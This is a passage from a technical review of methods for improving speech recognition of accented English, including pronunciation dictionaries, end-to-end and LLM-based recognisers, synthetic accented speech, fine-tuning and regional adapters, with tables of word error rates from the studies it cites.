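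Neural acoustic models reduced the need to select a model for each accent. Najafian (2016), in *Acoustic model selection for recognition of regional accented speech*, found that an unadapted neural model did better than an older model adapted first to the accent and then to the speaker. In a later test on the same corpus, Najafian and Russell (2020), in *Automatic accent identification as an analytical tool*, reported a word error rate (WER) of 6.9% for the neural model and 7.4% for the older one. The neural model's WER still differed by accent, at 2.9% for standard southern English and 13.4% for Glasgow.

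They then added accented speech to the neural model's training data:

| Speech added | Amount | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.9% |
| The test speaker's own accent | 40 minutes | 5.1% |
| The test speaker's broad accent group | 2.25 hours | 4.9% |
| A mixture of all 14 accents | 2.25 hours | 4.9% |
| Scottish accents only, for all test speakers | 2.25 hours | 4.7% |
| A mixture of all 14 accents | 8.96 hours | 4.4% |

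The second and third rows show how the recogniser would perform if it always selected the right model, but a single model trained on a mixture did just as well. Narrower groups leave less training speech for each model, which can cancel out the benefit of a closer match. Developers of regional dictionaries face the same trade-off when they derive rules from recordings.

Najafian and Russell suggest that Scottish speech was particularly useful because it differed most from the original training data. But its advantage over the mixture was only 0.2 points, or about 50 words in a test of roughly 26,000. They also tried only one selection of recordings for each condition.

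### Misidentified and mixed accents

The identifier in this later test did not require a transcript of the speech. It chose the correct one of 14 accents for 76.8% of speakers and the correct broad group (northern English, southern English, Scottish or Irish) for 89.8%. It identified every speaker from the Scottish Highlands but only about half of those from North Wales, and it mostly mistook the rest for northern English speakers.

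When a recogniser chooses a dictionary by identifying the speaker's accent, some identification errors matter much more than others. Confusing a Hull accent with a Lancashire one may make no difference, because the recogniser would probably use a northern dictionary for both. But the program assigned 18% of southern English speakers to the northern group, and a northern dictionary would give them the wrong vowels in "bath" and "cup". The recogniser could reduce this risk by using the national dictionary whenever the identification is uncertain.

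Speech in accents that are hard to identify tends to be easier to recognise. Across the 14 accents, Najafian and Russell found a correlation of about −0.75 between the identification error rate and the WER. Glasgow and the Scottish Highlands had the highest WERs and the fewest identification errors. Accents close to the standard are easy to confuse with their neighbours, but their speakers have less to gain from a special dictionary.

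A recogniser can also select an accent without a separate identifier. Kamper ran five recognisers in parallel, one for each South African accent, and kept the highest-scoring output. This sometimes selected the "wrong" accent, but overall recognition was slightly better than when the true accent was known. Another group's model may have fitted some speakers better. However, running five recognisers takes about five times as much computing as running one.

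No single accent label fully fits people with mixed accents, so Najafian and colleagues tried adapting the acoustic model to the nine most similar speakers, whatever their region. This gave a WER of 15.6%, slightly worse than the 14.8% from using the identified accent. But the ABI corpus was a poor test of this method, because nearly all its speakers had spent their whole lives in one place. Someone who had moved from Glasgow to London might benefit more.

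Choosing accent features separately also limits the damage from a mistake. If software wrongly gives a speaker a southern English dictionary, it may remove the R from the pronunciations of "four", "car" and "hard" and change several vowels. If it gets only the "bath" feature wrong, the rest of the speaker's personal dictionary still fits.

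## Recognisers that have no pronunciation dictionary

Regional and personal dictionaries work only in a recogniser that looks words up, and most current recognisers do not. An end-to-end recogniser goes straight from the recording X to pieces of text y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, which may be letters or groups of letters:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

In a hybrid recogniser, the dictionary has its own term, P(Q | W), which a developer can change without changing the others. In a recogniser with no dictionary, one network computes every term, and what it has learned about sounds, spelling and likely phrases is spread over the same millions or billions of weights. No weight represents the first sound of "thin", so a developer has no separate entry for that sound to replace with T.

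The network learns pronunciation from recordings paired with their transcripts. Suppose a speaker in the training data says "thin slices" with a T, and the network gives "thin" a probability of 0.2 and "tin" 0.7. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct text, here −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If the probability of "thin" rises to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. The same adjustment makes "th" slightly more likely for similar sounds in other words, so after enough examples the network has learned something like a substitution rule without anyone writing one.

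The network processes more than one word at a time, so it can learn that a speaker who uses one Indian English sound will probably use others. A dictionary with fixed probabilities can't do this because it treats each word separately. But the network needs recordings to learn a pronunciation, whereas a developer can add T IH N to a dictionary in a minute without having heard anyone say it.

### Experiments with and without a dictionary

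Researchers can put a dictionary back by training the network to output phones, which a separate dictionary and language model then turn into words, as in a hybrid system. Sainath and colleagues at Google compared this arrangement with one that output letters and needed no dictionary. After training on 12,500 hours of American voice searches, their better network design had a word error rate (WER) of 8.6% with phones and 8.0% with letters.

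They then trained one network of each kind on about 27,500 hours of speech from several countries. The phone version used a single dictionary for every country.

| Test speakers | Letters, no dictionary | Phones, shared dictionary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 18.4% | 31.6% | 13.2 points |
| Britain | 14.1% | 18.1% | 4.0 points |
| South Africa | 13.8% | 18.6% | 4.8 points |
| Nigeria and Ghana | 34.5% | 39.0% | 4.5 points |
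| Kenya | 19.9% | 24.8% | 4.9 points |

The shared dictionary harmed recognition far more for Indian speakers than for any other group. Their WER was 4.3 points higher than British speakers' with letters and 13.5 points higher with phones. Retraining did not compensate for the mismatch between the dictionary and their pronunciation, perhaps because one network had to learn a single sound for each phone from speakers who pronounce it differently.

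An Indian English dictionary might have recovered some of those 13 points, but Sainath and colleagues did not try one. Not all the extra errors were about pronunciation. When a searcher said "50 cents", meaning the rapper 50 Cent, the phone version wrote "$0.50". It also confused words that sound alike, such as "Reese" and "Rhys". Its successes were mostly names and rare words. It recognised "Ronkonkoma", a place in New York State, and spelled "Lindbergh" correctly, helped by the dictionary and by a language model trained on a billion words.

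Those networks had an enormous amount of training speech. Irie, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2019), in *On the Choice of Modeling Unit for Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition*, asked whether a dictionary helps when there is less. They trained on 100, 460 and 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested on the clean recordings:

| Training speech | Phones with a dictionary | Letters | Word pieces |
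|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 14.3% | 12.0% | 12.9% |
| 460 hours | 8.5% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| 960 hours | 6.2% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

The phone version did worst every time, although it was the only one with an external language model. The dictionary also created problems. When a word had several pronunciations, Irie and colleagues picked one at random for training, so some labels must have been wrong. During recognition, the network gave identical scores to words with identical phones. When the speaker said "shoes", the list of likely transcripts filled up with "shews", "shoos" and "shues", which left less room for real alternatives elsewhere in the sentence.

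They had more success with phones when they used the phone network as a second scorer for eight transcripts from the word-piece network, which lowered the WER from 4.7% to 4.3%. The phone network's scores also helped to correct the spelling of a name from "bartly" to "bartley". But a letter network used in the same way also lowered the WER to 4.3%, so the improvement may have come from combining two networks rather than from knowledge of pronunciation.

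In the newer designs that Rossenbach and colleagues compared, choosing between phones and word pieces made little difference. However, many end-to-end designs let the network output a "blank" when it has no new label to add, which complicates adapting a dictionary. Rossenbach and colleagues consider alternative pronunciations well defined only in their hybrid recogniser, which has no blank. In the others, a developer can replace the entry for "thin" but cannot properly list both pronunciations.

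### What current systems do

*Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark* (2025) explains why developers valued pronunciation dictionaries before end-to-end systems replaced them. Few users want a transcript written in phones (individual speech sounds). The dictionary connected these sounds to knowledge about words, so that the likely sentence could help identify an unclear sound. An end-to-end network makes that connection internally.

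Many of the newest recognisers attach a speech encoder to a large language model, the kind used in chatbots. A small network called a projection layer converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model writes the transcript. The language model can already estimate well which sentences are likely. It also accepts written instructions, which gives developers a new way to supply pronunciations.

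### Names with listed pronunciations

Contextual biasing gives a recogniser a list of likely words, such as the names in someone's phone, and makes it more likely to output them. An ordinary list contains only spellings, so it helps little with "Siobhan" if the name was rare in the network's training data and the network matches its letters to their usual English sounds.

*PAC* (2025) describes a recogniser based on a large language model that takes spellings and phones together, so the entry for "Siobhan" could include SH AH V AO N. The first of two training stages varies the list at random. The list sometimes gives spellings with phones, sometimes includes misleading words with similar spellings, and sometimes gives spellings alone, so the model learns to use the phones without depending on them. The second stage combines reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs, with deliberately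 altered labels to teach the model to distinguish words that are easy to confuse.

This is the closest thing to a dictionary entry that an end-to-end recogniser has. A bank in Chennai could list its customers' names with local pronunciations without changing the network's weights. But the method was designed for rare words, and *PAC* does not test it as a remedy for accents. A list of names is short, whereas an accent that turns TH into T affects thousands of ordinary words. Listing them all would bring back the confusion between "thin" and "tin" that a large dictionary causes.

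### Writing phones before words

In another approach, Poncelet and Van hamme (2026, *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition*) trained a speech encoder and a language model to output a line of phones (speech sounds) followed by the transcript. For "hello guys", the model outputs HH AH L OW G AY Z and then the words.

At first this made the model too dependent on its own phones. Poncelet and Van hamme found that the language model used the recording to write the phones but hardly used it to write the words, so one wrong phone could cause a wrong word. They fixed this by training the model to write phones before the transcript in a random part of the examples and the transcript alone in the rest.

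| Training speech | Ordinary training | Mixed training, words only in the test | Mixed training, phones first in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks, 100 hours | 8.9% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Audiobooks, 100 hours | 7.3% | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| Audiobooks, 960 hours | 4.4% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Flemish Dutch, 240 hours | 13.1% | 12.6% | 10.2% |

The benefit was greatest on the TED talks, where the WER fell by a quarter. In one talk, the recogniser with ordinary training wrote "look at their ballots" for "look at their bellies", while the version that wrote phones before words got it right. With 960 hours of audiobooks, training on phones still helped, but writing them out in the test gave worse results than writing only the words. Writing out phones also makes the recogniser slower, because the output is longer.

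This method takes its phones from a dictionary and uses forced alignment to choose between listed pronunciations, so an adapted dictionary can affect it. Poncelet and Van hamme say the method needs a decent dictionary for the language or accent. They did not report results by accent, and it is not obvious that accented entries would help. With the standard entry, the model learns to output TH for an Indian speaker's T, which leads easily to "thin". With the adapted entry, it outputs T IH N and then has to choose between "thin" and "tin".

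In the Flemish experiment, linguists had corrected the phones by hand for 25 of the 240 hours of speech. Using their corrections reduced the WER only from 10.2% to 10.0%. This suggests that more accurate labels help only slightly, but the evidence is limited because about nine tenths of the speech had no hand corrections.

A stricter version splits the work between two models. In *Advancing LLM-based phoneme-to-grapheme for multilingual speech recognition* (2026), one model turns speech into phones and a language model turns the phones into text without hearing the recording. The probability of a text Y adds up the contributions of different phone sequences H:

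P(Y | X) = Σ P(H | X) × P(Y | H)

*Phoneme-based speech recognition driven by large language models and sampling marginalization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents this design as a replacement for the older search through a dictionary and language model. In the paper's tests on Polish and German, it was more accurate than connecting a speech encoder directly to a language model.

The second term, P(Y | H), does the job of the dictionary and the language model together, and a developer could adapt it without any recordings. The method would be to convert ordinary text into accented phones with an adapted dictionary and train the language model to convert them back. Here is an invented example, in which the first model hears "thin slices" and gives T a probability of 0.7 and TH 0.3:

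| Second model trained on | P("thin") if the phones are TH IH N | P("thin") if they are T IH N | Total for "thin" | Total for "tin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard phones | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Standard and accented phones | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.71 | 0.25 |

The extra training teaches the second model that T IH N before "slices" is probably "thin". Neither paper tests this on accented English, so this use of an adapted dictionary is plausible but unproven.

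### Bias in models that output phones

A two-stage recogniser depends on its phone model, which may work better for some speakers than for others. In June 2026 Saha and colleagues tested two such models, ZIPA and WhisperIPA. One collection they used, from the loudspeaker company Sonos, contains voice commands read by people in the United States. It has six regional groups of native speakers and two groups of non-native speakers, labelled Asian and Latino. The regional groups include native speakers of every ethnicity, so the comparison is mainly about second-language accents.

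Both models had their highest phone error rates for the Latino and Asian groups. The table gives the extra errors compared with the six regional groups, in percentage points:

| Group | ZIPA | ZIPA, lenient scoring | WhisperIPA | WhisperIPA, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 6.2–7.3 | 3.9–4.7 | 6.9–8.6 | 3.6–4.8 |
| Asian | 2.9–4.0 | 1.8–2.6 | 4.9–6.6 | 2.9–4.1 |

Saha and colleagues took standard pronunciations as the correct answers, so the ordinary score penalises accurate transcriptions of an accent. The lenient score accepts some substitutions, such as D for the first sound of "then", S for Z, and the vowel of "beat" for that of "bit". Accepting these removed between about a third and half of the extra errors.

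Saha and colleagues conclude that minor differences in pronunciation do not fully explain the gaps. This holds for the substitutions on their list, but the list cannot cover every feature of an accent, such as dropped consonants or added vowels. Some of the remaining "errors" may be accurate transcriptions of what people said. Separating these from real errors would require a study with phones labelled by linguists.

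The choice of remedy depends on whether the phone model transcribes the accented sound correctly. If a speaker pronounces "thin" with a T and the model outputs T, a second stage adapted to the accent can still find the word, but an adapted dictionary cannot correct the error if the model outputs K.

### Making accented speech from a dictionary

An adapted dictionary can also help to produce training recordings for a recogniser that needs no dictionary of its own. The developer converts a text to accented phones, has speech synthesis software read them aloud, and trains the recogniser on the audio with the original text as its transcript.

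The parts of this method exist separately. Baby and colleagues used their Hindi-influenced English dictionary to synthesise speech, and listeners preferred the result, but nobody trained a recogniser on that speech. *Accent Vector* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Lertpetchpun that changed one accent into another by replacing and deleting phones before synthesis. Applying more of the replacement and deletion rules made the accent stronger.

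Their own method avoids rules. They further train a multilingual speech synthesiser on Spanish recordings labelled as English, then subtract the old weights from the new ones to get an "accent vector". They multiply this vector by a chosen strength and add it to the original synthesiser's weights. The synthesiser then reads English with a Spanish accent, including changes in rhythm that a list of phones cannot describe. This result is also about synthetic voices, and they did not train a recogniser on them.

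The best evidence about recognition comes from an older study that did not use a dictionary. In *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to convert American recordings into seven other accents, and produced 53 hours of converted speech for each. They then trained two recognisers on a mixture of 80% real and 20% converted speech. One started from scratch, and the other had been pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled American speech.

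| Test speakers | From scratch: real speech only | With seven synthetic accents | Pre-trained: real speech only | With seven synthetic accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic accent | 24.7% | 23.4% | 26.9% | 29.4% |
| Hindi accent | 23.5% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| Mandarin accent | 33.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| European accents, not synthesised | 37.9% | 37.6% | 43.4% | 43.1% |

The first recogniser improved by 1 to 2 points on accents included in its training data as synthetic speech, while the pre-trained one got worse by 1 to 3. Neither improved noticeably on new accents. Even the small gains may be overstated, because the accent converter was trained on the same collection of speakers that supplied the Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin tests. The pre-trained recogniser's result is more worrying because most current recognisers are pre-trained. Klumpp and colleagues suspect that such a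 model needs accented speech in its pre-training data.

### Training on more speakers

The main alternative to all these methods is to record people with the accent and train on their speech. For an end-to-end network, this usually means fine-tuning rather than MLLR.

The hours of speech needed for fine-tuning depend on the network's earlier training. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper with increasing amounts of speech. The WER for Afrikaans fell from 26.4% with one hour to 2.1% within 50 hours, and for Luganda from 98.9% with one hour to 20.5% with 200. The steepest improvements mostly came in the first 50 hours. A new accent of English should take fewer hours than a whole language, since the network has already been trained on English words.

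The mix of speakers matters as well as the number of hours. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, varied these factors separately. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on American audiobook readers and tested it on speakers with six second-language accents that were not in this training data. They report the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words.

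With the total fixed at five hours, the number of speakers made a clear difference:

| Speakers | Minutes from each | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 17.3% |
| 10 | 30 | 15.9% |
| 15 | 20 | 15.7% |

Adding more recordings from one person did little to reduce errors on other accents. Yong and colleagues increased the recordings of a single American speaker to 40 hours. Errors on American speech kept falling, but the error rate on the second-language accents stayed at around 20%. The network was presumably learning that one person's speech habits in more detail.

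Their most surprising result is that more variety in accents barely helped. They kept the number of speakers at 20, with an hour of speech each, and replaced up to four of the Americans with speakers from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, one from each country. The error rate fell slightly at first and then rose again. The pattern was the same in Spanish, and variety brought no benefit in Mandarin.

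This does not mean that developers can ignore accents when they recruit speakers. Four people out of 20 is a small share, and all four were native speakers, whereas the people in the test had first languages that included Hindi, Korean and Arabic. The experiment tested whether training on some accents helps a network recognise different ones. It provides little evidence on the value of recording Hindi speakers to build a recogniser for Hindi speakers, which is what a developer normally wants to do. For a fixed budget, though, recording 15 people for 20 minutes each looks better than recording five people for an hour each.

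### An adapter for each region

Fine-tuning a whole network for every accent would leave the developer with many large models to store and run. An adapter is a small addition to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, called LoRA, changes a table of weights W to

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. With B and A only 32 wide and 32 high, they contain 128,000 numbers between them, or 3.2% as many, and training changes only those. Removing the adapter restores the original network exactly.

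In *Beyond WER* (September 2026), Husain, Pandey and Singh reported results for an English-learning app with users in India, Indonesia and Latin America. They trained a separate adapter for each region on about 9,000 short recordings, which took around six hours on one graphics processor. They chose the recordings at random for one set of adapters, and for another they favoured transcripts with capitalised words and abbreviations, which usually contain names.

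| Region | Whisper | Base model, no adapter | Adapter, random recordings | Adapter, name-rich recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 9.6% | 11.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Indonesia | 12.7% | 13.2% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Latin America | 16.4% | 16.8% | 10.8% | 10.0% |

The adapters trained on name-rich recordings removed 40% to 46% of the base model's errors. In India, the share of names the model got right rose from 65% to 74% after training on random recordings, and to 80% after training on name-rich ones. So a network can learn many local names from examples, without anyone listing their pronunciations.

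Several things may have inflated the improvement. The test used word-for-word transcripts, including every "um" and "uh". The base model left out most of these and the adapted models kept most of them, which would lower the WER even if the adapted models recognised accented words no better. Google's Gemini model also wrote the transcripts for both training and testing, so the adapters were scored against the output of the same system they had been trained to match. People checked only 250 recordings per region.

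The experiment also does not show that each region needs its own adapter. Husain and colleagues trained a further adapter on speakers from other regions, but they do not report results for a single adapter trained on India, Indonesia and Latin America together. They cite a study by Bagat, Illina and Vincent in which separate adapters for each accent did better than a shared one. In Najafian and Russell's British results, however, training on a mixture of accents worked as well as training on the speaker's own. A developer should try a shared adapter first, because it can be used without knowing where the user comes from.

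### Jamaican Patois

Fine-tuning can also help where the difference from standard English goes well beyond accent. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, collected 42.6 hours of Jamaican songs in 30-second clips and transcribed them by hand. Whisper's large model, without any extra training, had a WER of 89%. They fine-tuned four smaller versions of Whisper:

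| Training speech | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 79% | 69% | 51% | 40% |
| 35 hours | 73% | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| 40 hours | 70% | 58% | 41% | 30% |

After 20 hours of training, even the tiny model did better than the large one, which is about 50 times its size. Madden and colleagues did not have enough computing power to fine-tune the large model. The medium model had the best result, 30%.

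Patois, also called Jamaican Creole, has its own words and grammar as well as its own sounds, so these figures do not measure what fine-tuning does for an accent. *TRIDENT*, the paper on Caribbean emergency calls, gives the example "mi granmodda drop dung an she nah move". If a recogniser wrote "my grandmother dropped down and she is not moving", a dispatcher would understand it, but the WER would be 100%, because seven of the eight words are different and there is one extra word. Part of the fall from 89% to 30% must come from learning how the transcribers spelled Patois. A dictionary that listed new pronunciations for English words would not have produced "granmodda" or "nah".

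The recordings are also songs, and backing instruments and rhythm make songs hard to transcribe in any language, so Whisper might do better on Jamaican conversation. Training used 40 of the 42.6 hours, which left very little for testing, and the paper does not say whether clips from one song could appear in both the training and test sets.

Madden and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, with M for the number of weights in the model and D for the hours of speech:

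WER = 158.06 × M^−0.255 × D^−0.269

Doubling the hours of speech multiplies the WER by 2^−0.269, or 0.83, and doubling the size of the model multiplies it by 0.84. The two effects are almost equal, although *TRIDENT* cites the formula as evidence that more speech helps more than a larger model. To cut the WER from 30% to 10% with the medium model, a developer would need about 60 times as much speech, or 2,400 hours. That is far outside the range of the experiment, so the figure only roughly indicates how quickly the returns diminish.

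A WER of 30% is still too high to rely on in an emergency. *TRIDENT* proposes a system that alerts dispatchers when the recogniser's confidence is low, so that they can listen to the caller themselves, and moves calls up the queue if the caller also sounds distressed. The system has not yet been tested on real calls, but its principle is easy to apply. A recogniser that cannot be made accurate for a group of speakers should at least flag its low-confidence transcripts.

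### A smaller gap with more errors

Fine-tuning on one group's speech can damage recognition for another, because it overwrites some of what the network learned earlier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported a bad case of this in *Mitigating bias against non-native accents*. They had trained a Dutch recogniser on 380 hours of standard speech. They had another 36 hours from native children, teenagers and older people and from non-native speakers. They also made altered copies of the non-native recordings by changing the speed or converting the voice to another speaker's.

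They then either trained a new recogniser on all the data or fine-tuned the original on only the new recordings and copies. "Dialogue" in the table means people talking to a machine.

| Training | Native, broadcast news | Native, dialogue | Non-native, dialogue | Gap in dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speech only | 9.6% | 30.8% | 60.3% | 29.5 points |
| Everything together | 9.3% | 19.6% | 32.2% | 12.6 points |
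| Fine-tuned on the new speech | 43.8% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 10.1 points |

Fine-tuning produced the smallest gap between native and non-native speakers in dialogue, but only because recognition got worse for both groups, and more so for native speakers. Non-native speakers' WER was slightly higher than with joint training. On native broadcast news, WER more than quadrupled.

The non-native dialogue test lasted only 22 minutes, so the difference between 32.2% and 34.0% could be chance. The loss of accuracy on broadcast news is far too large to be chance. Training on all the data together avoided that loss and still removed more than half of the original gap. When retraining from scratch is too expensive, a developer can mix standard recordings into the fine-tuning, or use an adapter and switch it off for speakers who do not need it. With either method, the test has to include speakers the recogniser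 already handled well.

### Choosing a remedy

The right starting point depends on the recogniser, the recordings available, what the developer can change and the most common kind of error. The hours in this table are rough guides. For Kamper and colleagues' South African newsreaders, most of the improvement came within about ten hours of recordings, while Whisper's gains on African languages began to slow at 50 hours. Conversation and noisy recordings will usually need more.

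| System | Accented speech available | What the developer can change | Main kind of error | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | None | Dictionary | One phone for another, as in "tin" for "thin" | Weighted variants, using phones the acoustic model already knows |
| Hybrid | Under 10 hours | Dictionary and acoustic model | One phone for another in many words | Adapt the acoustic model with the new dictionary in place |
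| Hybrid | 10 hours or more | Dictionary and acoustic model | Sounds that fall between two phones | Retrain the acoustic model, then add entries for dropped sounds, added sounds and particular words |
| Hybrid | Any amount | Dictionary and language model | Missing local words | Add the words to both |
| Phone model followed by a language model | None | Language model | Correct accented phones, wrong word | As an experiment, train the language model on phones from an adapted dictionary |
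| End-to-end | None | List of expected words | Names | Supply the names, with pronunciations if the system accepts them |
| End-to-end | None | Network weights | Accent errors in many words | Record many speakers for a short time each; test synthetic speech before relying on it |
| End-to-end | Up to 50 hours | Network weights | Accent errors in many words | One shared adapter, or fine-tuning with standard speech mixed in |
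| End-to-end | More than 50 hours | Network weights | Accent errors in many words | Train on accented and standard speech together |
| End-to-end | 20 hours or more | Network weights | Different words and grammar, as in Patois | Fine-tune on transcripts that use the variety's own words and spelling |
| Closed commercial service | Enough for a test | Nothing | Any | Compare rival services on the same speakers, and have a person check doubtful transcripts |
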